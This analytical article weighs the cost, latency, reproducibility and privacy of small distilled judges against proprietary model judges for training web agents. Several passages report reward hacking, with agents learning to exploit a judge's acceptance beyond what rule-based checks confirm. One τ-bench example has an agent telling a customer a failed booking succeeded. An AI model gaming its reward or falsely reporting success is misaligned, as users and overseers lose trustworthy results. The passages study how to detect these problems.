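A small judge saves roughly $530 in a typical OpenWebRL run, which could cover the cost of building it in the first run, excluding labor. The GPUs that train the agent probably cost more than the proprietary judge did, and some proprietary models are now so cheap that most of the saving disappears. Other benefits, such as fixed weights and control over latency, may matter more than the price.

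### OpenWebRL's judging bill

The 43,200 GPT-4.1 verdicts in a typical run cost Yang and colleagues about $545.50, or 1.26 cents each. At that price, the 12,500 labels for their small judge would cost about $158. They count the full $545.50 as the saving per experiment, without subtracting the cost of the labels or of training and running the small judge.

Yang and colleagues don't report those other costs, so the figures here are estimates. Wan and colleagues trained their 9-billion-parameter judge, SeekJudge, for 41 hours on eight GPUs, which would cost $328 at an assumed rental price of $1 per GPU-hour. OpenWebRL's judge probably cost less to train, because it had far fewer training examples. Wan and colleagues also give a market price for running models of this size, $0.04 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. If a verdict takes 5,000 input tokens and 300 output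 tokens, the student's verdicts would cost about $11 per run.

| | First run | Each later run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 verdicts | $545 | $545 |
| Labels for the small judge | $158 | $0 |
| Training the small judge | $328 | $0 |
| Small judge's verdicts | $11 | $11 |
| Total with the small judge | $497 | $11 |

The number of runs needed to break even is

n = (Lc + F) / (V(c − s)),

where L is the number of labels, c the price of a teacher verdict, F the cost of training and testing the student, V the number of verdicts per run and s the cost of a student verdict. Here n is 486 / 534, or 0.91.

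Labor costs change this result more than computing costs do. If one person is paid $20 an hour to spend 12 hours checking the student's disagreements with GPT-4.1, n rises to 1.4. If an engineer paid $75 an hour also spends a 40-hour week on the judge, n rises to 7.

A developer who has already used GPT-4.1 as the judge in one run has 43,200 labeled attempts and needn't buy more to train a small judge. Yang and colleagues' labels may have come from such earlier runs, since their small judge learned from attempts that agents made during online training.

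Before reinforcement learning began, the researchers had a larger model attempt 15,601 tasks four times each, and they also used GPT-4.1 to judge which attempts were good demonstrations for the agent to imitate. At 1.26 cents per verdict, judging those 62,404 attempts would have cost about $790, more than the judging in the main stage of training.

Training the agent took about 300 hours on B200 GPUs, or $1,500 at an assumed $5 per hour. At that price, replacing GPT-4.1 as the judge would cut the combined bill for GPUs and judging by about 26% in later runs. The cut would be 37% at $3 per hour and 18% at $8. Including browser and server costs would make these percentages smaller.

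Some choices about the agent affect the budget more than the judge does. When Yang and colleagues let the agent see its two most recent screenshots instead of one, training time rose from about 240 to 400 GPU-hours. At $5 per GPU-hour, the extra screenshot cost about $800 but didn't consistently improve the agent.

### When the saving grows

A team that runs many experiments saves much more. Yang and colleagues compare about 16 training runs, including tests of different starting points, step limits and update rules. If every run needed the typical number of verdicts, judging them all would cost about $8,700 with GPT-4.1 and about $670 with the small judge.

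Training can also require many more verdicts than the number of attempts the agent learns from. Each of the 90 iterations collects 48 groups of five attempts with mixed rewards, for a total of 21,600 attempts. At least half of the 43,200 verdicts were therefore on groups the researchers discarded because every attempt had the same reward. A developer whose tasks are mostly too easy or too hard would discard more groups and pay for more verdicts.

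A more expensive teacher raises the price of labels and verdicts in the same proportion. At 43,200 verdicts per run, the 12,500 labels always cost 29% as much as having the teacher judge one run. The cost of training the student doesn't change, so a teacher ten times as expensive would lower the break-even point from 0.91 runs to 0.35.

A larger training set takes more runs to pay for itself. Sun and colleagues collected about 322,000 verdicts for OS-Shepherd. At OpenWebRL's price per verdict, these would cost about $4,100, as much as the judging in seven or eight runs.

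Judges that make several calls can be expensive even with a cheap model. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, WebJudge with GPT-5-mini used 70,700 tokens per attempt, 20 times as many as a simple prompt (3,500), and was slightly less accurate. Most of the extra tokens came from rating each screenshot in a separate call. At GPT-5-mini's input price of $0.25 per million tokens, 43,200 verdicts would cost about $760 with WebJudge and $38 with the simple prompt. The actual costs would be higher because output tokens cost eight times as much.

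A developer can limit this added cost by shrinking the extra screenshots. The same researchers compared 12 screenshots at a quarter of their original resolution with 48 at a sixteenth, which have the same total number of pixels. Accuracy differed by no more than a point, but it fell by 3 to 4 points with 192 screenshots at a sixty-fourth of the resolution.

Providers also convert images to tokens differently. The simple prompt used 3,500 tokens per attempt with GPT-5-mini but 14,300 with Gemini 3 Flash, so a lower price per token doesn't always mean a cheaper verdict.

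### When a slow verdict delays training

An update can't begin until the judge has scored every attempt in it, because each attempt's advantage depends on the average reward of its group. In OpenWebRL, the training program also needs the verdicts to check whether a group has mixed rewards and whether to collect more attempts.

Attempts finish at different times, so the judge can score most of them while the agent is still working on others. In the phone study, GPT-5-mini with the simple prompt took a median of 8.2 seconds per verdict. At that speed, 43,200 verdicts would take 98 hours one after another but 1.2 hours with 80 running in parallel, or about 50 seconds per iteration.

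The slowest verdicts cause more trouble than the average ones because one missing reward can hold up a whole update. Yang and colleagues allow the judge two minutes per verdict when they evaluate their agents. If each of 90 updates waited two minutes for a stuck call, the run would take three hours longer and waste 24 GPU-hours on eight GPUs, or 8% of the run's total.

Rate limits can create longer queues. Subramanian had to exclude two free hosted judges because their providers allowed only 1,000 requests per day. At that rate, the verdicts for one OpenWebRL run would take 43 days. Another hosted model returned server errors on 40% of trial calls. Paid services usually allow far more requests, but a training run can still exceed a limit when many attempts finish together. Excluding timed-out attempts from the update keeps false rewards out of training, but the developer has already paid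 for the browser and GPU time.

A developer who runs the judge locally avoids the provider's limits but has to supply enough GPUs for busy periods and pay for them while they are idle. If a run lasted 38 hours and the judge needed its own GPU at $1 per hour, the judge would cost $38 rather than the $11 estimated from token prices.

### SeekJudge starts before the attempt ends

Wan and colleagues designed SeekJudge to do part of its work during the agent's attempt. It can write its timeline of the agent's actions while the browser or desktop carries out the next ones, when the agent's GPUs would otherwise be idle. Only the final scores and the questions about screenshots have to wait until the attempt ends.

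The training program sends each screenshot and action to the judge's server as soon as it is available. The server sorts messages that arrive out of order. The developer therefore doesn't have to rewrite the training program to keep track of partly judged attempts.

Wan and colleagues measured the effect while training Qwen3-VL-8B on three groups of OSWorld tasks, one each for Chrome, presentation software and the operating system. "Overhead" is time beyond what the agent and its environment needed for their own work, mostly spent waiting for the judge.

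| Time per round of interaction | Judge after the attempt | Judge during the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, total | 61.0 s | 46.6 s |
| Chrome, overhead | 24.1 s | 8.1 s |
| All three groups, total | 58.5 s | 48.8 s |
| All three groups, overhead | 18.3 s | 7.9 s |

The overlap shortened each round by 17% on average. WebJudge could also save time by rating screenshots as they arrive. OpenWebRL-Judge-8B would save less because it makes a single call that requires the final answer. That call can still overlap with other attempts.

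SeekJudge was also the cheapest of four judges on 43 test cases, regardless of the number of screenshots. A judge built on OpenAI's Codex agent cost about a hundred times as much. Wan and colleagues calculated costs from tokens rather than GPU time, and treated repeated input as free because their server stores it between calls. Their server logs support that assumption, but the comparison leaves out the cost of idle GPUs.

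The low cost doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. On *AgentRewardBench*, SeekJudge had a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 79.2%, for an F1 of 76.6%, compared with an F1 of 72.7% for OpenWebRL-Judge-8B. Only about 5% of SeekJudge's training attempts were on the web, but they included different tasks on sites from the same benchmarks, so some of its lead may come from training on those sites.

Wan and colleagues also trained agents on rewards from SeekJudge. On average over two base models and the three groups of tasks, these agents succeeded on 29.8% of test tasks, compared with 26.5% for agents trained on OSWorld's rule-based checks. The standard error, estimated from repeated runs, is about 1.2 points, so the difference is probably real. It is also surprising, because the test was scored with the same kind of rule-based checks.

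One explanation is that the agents trained on checks became too specialized in their training tasks, of which there were only 12 to 24 per group. They did better than SeekJudge's agents on those tasks. SeekJudge's partial credit may also help its agents, but it can't be the whole explanation, because in an experiment on presentation software, an agent trained on SeekJudge's yes-or-no verdicts scored 35.9%, against 30.4% for one trained on the checks.

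The result doesn't show that SeekJudge can work without any checks. Before training, the researchers used about 1,000 attempts with rule-based labels to fit the small model that turns SeekJudge's ratings into a reward. With a version of that model fitted on other data, the agent in the presentation experiment scored 36.5% instead of 38.8%, still better than the agent trained on checks.

They also looked for reward hacking by scoring the same training attempts with both the judge and the checks. For Qwen3-VL-8B, SeekJudge's acceptance rate rose by 13.7 points during training, while the success rate measured by the checks rose by 9.5, leaving 4.2 points unconfirmed. For CUAJudge, a competing judge, 25 points were unconfirmed. A judge's cost per verdict is therefore a poor guide to its value, because an agent that learns to exploit a cheap judge wastes the rest of the training budget.

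### Reproducibility and privacy

A developer who keeps a small judge's weights can use the same judge next year, and other researchers can use it if the developer publishes the weights. A provider can change or withdraw a hosted model. If that happens between two experiments, a difference in the agents' results might come from the change in judge.

Even an unchanged hosted model can give different answers to the same question. When the phone study's simple judge graded the same 100 attempts three times, its verdict changed on 6 attempts with GPT-5-mini and on 4 with Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's interface doesn't let users turn off random sampling for the GPT-5 models.

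Hosting alone doesn't make a judge this unstable. Subramanian sent 50 questions twice to each of five hosted decision models. Four gave the same decision both times on every question, and one of those also returned exactly the same probabilities. But users can't always tell which model they are using. Subramanian couldn't tell which tier of GPT-5.6 was answering and had to assume the price.

A local judge also lets a developer keep trajectories private. Screenshots from a company's internal software or a user's email account may contain information that the developer isn't allowed to send to another company. Distillation only partly solves this, because the developer still has to send the training trajectories to the teacher. The developer could collect those from test accounts with invented data, then use the student on real accounts.

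### Prompting a cheaper model

The simplest alternative is to prompt a cheap model without any training. The table uses the earlier assumption of 5,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens per verdict. The prices for the open model and GPT-5-mini come from Wan and colleagues, and the rest come from Subramanian.

| Judge | Price per million tokens, input / output | 43,200 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Open 9B model | $0.04 / $0.20 | $11 |
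| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $28 |
| GPT-5-mini | $0.25 / $2.00 | $80 |
| GPT-5.6 | $2.00 / $12.00 | $588 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 / $20.00 | $1,123 |

A distilled judge that costs $486 to build would break even after about 7 runs compared with GPT-5-mini, or about 29 compared with Haiku 5.5. These estimates depend on token counts, and a model that writes out long reasoning would cost more. Still, a small team that plans only a few runs has little financial reason to distill a judge if one of the cheap models is accurate enough.

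A cheap model still needs testing before it supplies rewards. Haiku 5.5 tends to reject good attempts at web tasks, and the undistilled 8B judge in Yang and colleagues' experiment led to reward hacking.

A prompted judge is also easier to replace. When a better model appears, the developer can change one setting and repeat the accuracy test. To upgrade a distilled judge, the developer would have to buy new labels and retrain it.

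### Optimizing the rubric

A developer can also improve a judge's instructions without changing its weights. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RubricForge. It starts with a general rubric and a small set of attempts with known outcomes. The judge scores some of the attempts, and a language model reads the ones the judge got wrong, along with the correct labels, and revises the rubric. The method keeps a new rubric if it does at least as well as the best earlier one on a separate set of attempts. After several rounds, the developer uses the best rubric, without further changes, to judge new attempts.

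Quinn and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines, they used 111 labeled attempts and 208 judging calls. The final rubric had five criteria, including whether the agent had verified the order and completed the request. In one case, the airline's booking tool returned an error because the payment amount was wrong, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The judge accepted this attempt under the general rubric and rejected it under the new one.

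On 62 test attempts, the new rubric reduced false positives from 9 to 6 out of 52 failures. That is a reduction of one third, or only three attempts, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half as many. Accuracy rose from 72.6% to 77.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.248). On WebShop, a simulated online store, false positives fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47.

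Neither version would be a good source of rewards. Both accepted only 2 of the 10 successful attempts (20%) on τ-bench. With the new rubric, the judge also accepted 11.5% of failures, so its rewards would only weakly favor success. Better instructions can't do much for a model that struggles to follow the attempt.

The method also counts an attempt as failed when the call to the judge fails, which is cautious for deciding whether to release an agent but unsuitable for training.

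Rubric optimization may be more useful for a stronger judge, including a teacher. Wan and colleagues did something similar when they refined DeepSeek's prompt before creating SeekJudge's training data. Rubric optimization needs few labels, but they have to be reliable. Having people label 111 attempts, at 14 minutes each and $20 an hour, would cost about $520, more than three times as much as OpenWebRL's 12,500 teacher labels.

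### Decision models

Decision models such as Kev-4B are fast because they make each judgment in one pass, without generating text. On a laptop GPU, Kev-4B took 0.70 seconds per judgment, compared with a median of 117 seconds for Qwen3.5-4B, a model of the same size that reasoned first. At Kev-4B's speed, that laptop could make 43,200 judgments in 8.4 hours. But Subramanian timed both models on written answers, and a long web page would take longer to judge.

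Kev-4B's developer started from Qwen3.5-4B-Base and trained a small set of added weights and a new output layer. The training data included public classification datasets, computer-generated policies and rules, and consumer complaints, but apparently no teacher verdicts on web agents. Given that, Kev-4B's 65.3% precision and 88.0% recall on 292 *AgentRewardBench* attempts are fairly impressive, though its precision is still well below that of OpenWebRL-Judge-8B on the full benchmark.

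Decision models and distillation can be combined. A developer could train Kev-4B on a teacher's verdicts about web attempts, but Subramanian didn't test this.

A larger model can also help a decision model by doing some work once per task. In one of Subramanian's tests, the judge had to pick a correct response from 16. GPT-5.6 wrote one reference answer for each question, and the decision model Jev compared all 16 responses with it. Jev picked a correct response 90.8% of the time, at half a cent per question. When GPT-5.6 judged the responses itself, with reasoning, it reached 91.2% at 8.3 cents per question.

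Web training can also reuse work across attempts at the same task. Yang and colleagues' agent made about 54,000 attempts at 2,200 tasks, or roughly 25 per task. A list of requirements, such as "the cereal is the cheapest one" and "the order is complete", stays the same for every attempt, while a reference answer would be hard to reuse on a live website because prices and search results change. Subramanian had Haiku 5.5 write lists of this kind for about 16 cents per 1,000 prompts. At that rate, lists for all 2,200 tasks would cost about 35 cents. Subramanian's lists raised Kev-4B's accuracy from 71.8% to 81.1% on a test of whether written answers follow instructions, but the strongest decision models gained little from them.

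### Weblica still uses GPT-4o

Some recent projects still pay for a proprietary judge. *Weblica*, published by Apple researchers in May 2026, uses GPT-4o to supply the rewards for reinforcement learning on 20,000 tasks. A language-model judge also selected the 51,700 successful attempts that the agent first learned to imitate. This required at least that many verdicts, which would cost about $650 at OpenWebRL's price.

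The researchers built copies of websites that run locally so that they could repeat their experiments under the same conditions. The copies respond to an action in 50 to 150 milliseconds, compared with about 1.5 seconds for a live site, and make training 30% to 40% faster overall. Faster websites leave less time to hide a slow verdict, so a local judge could be especially useful here. It would also remove an obstacle to repeating the experiments, since reproducing the rewards exactly requires access to the same version of GPT-4o.
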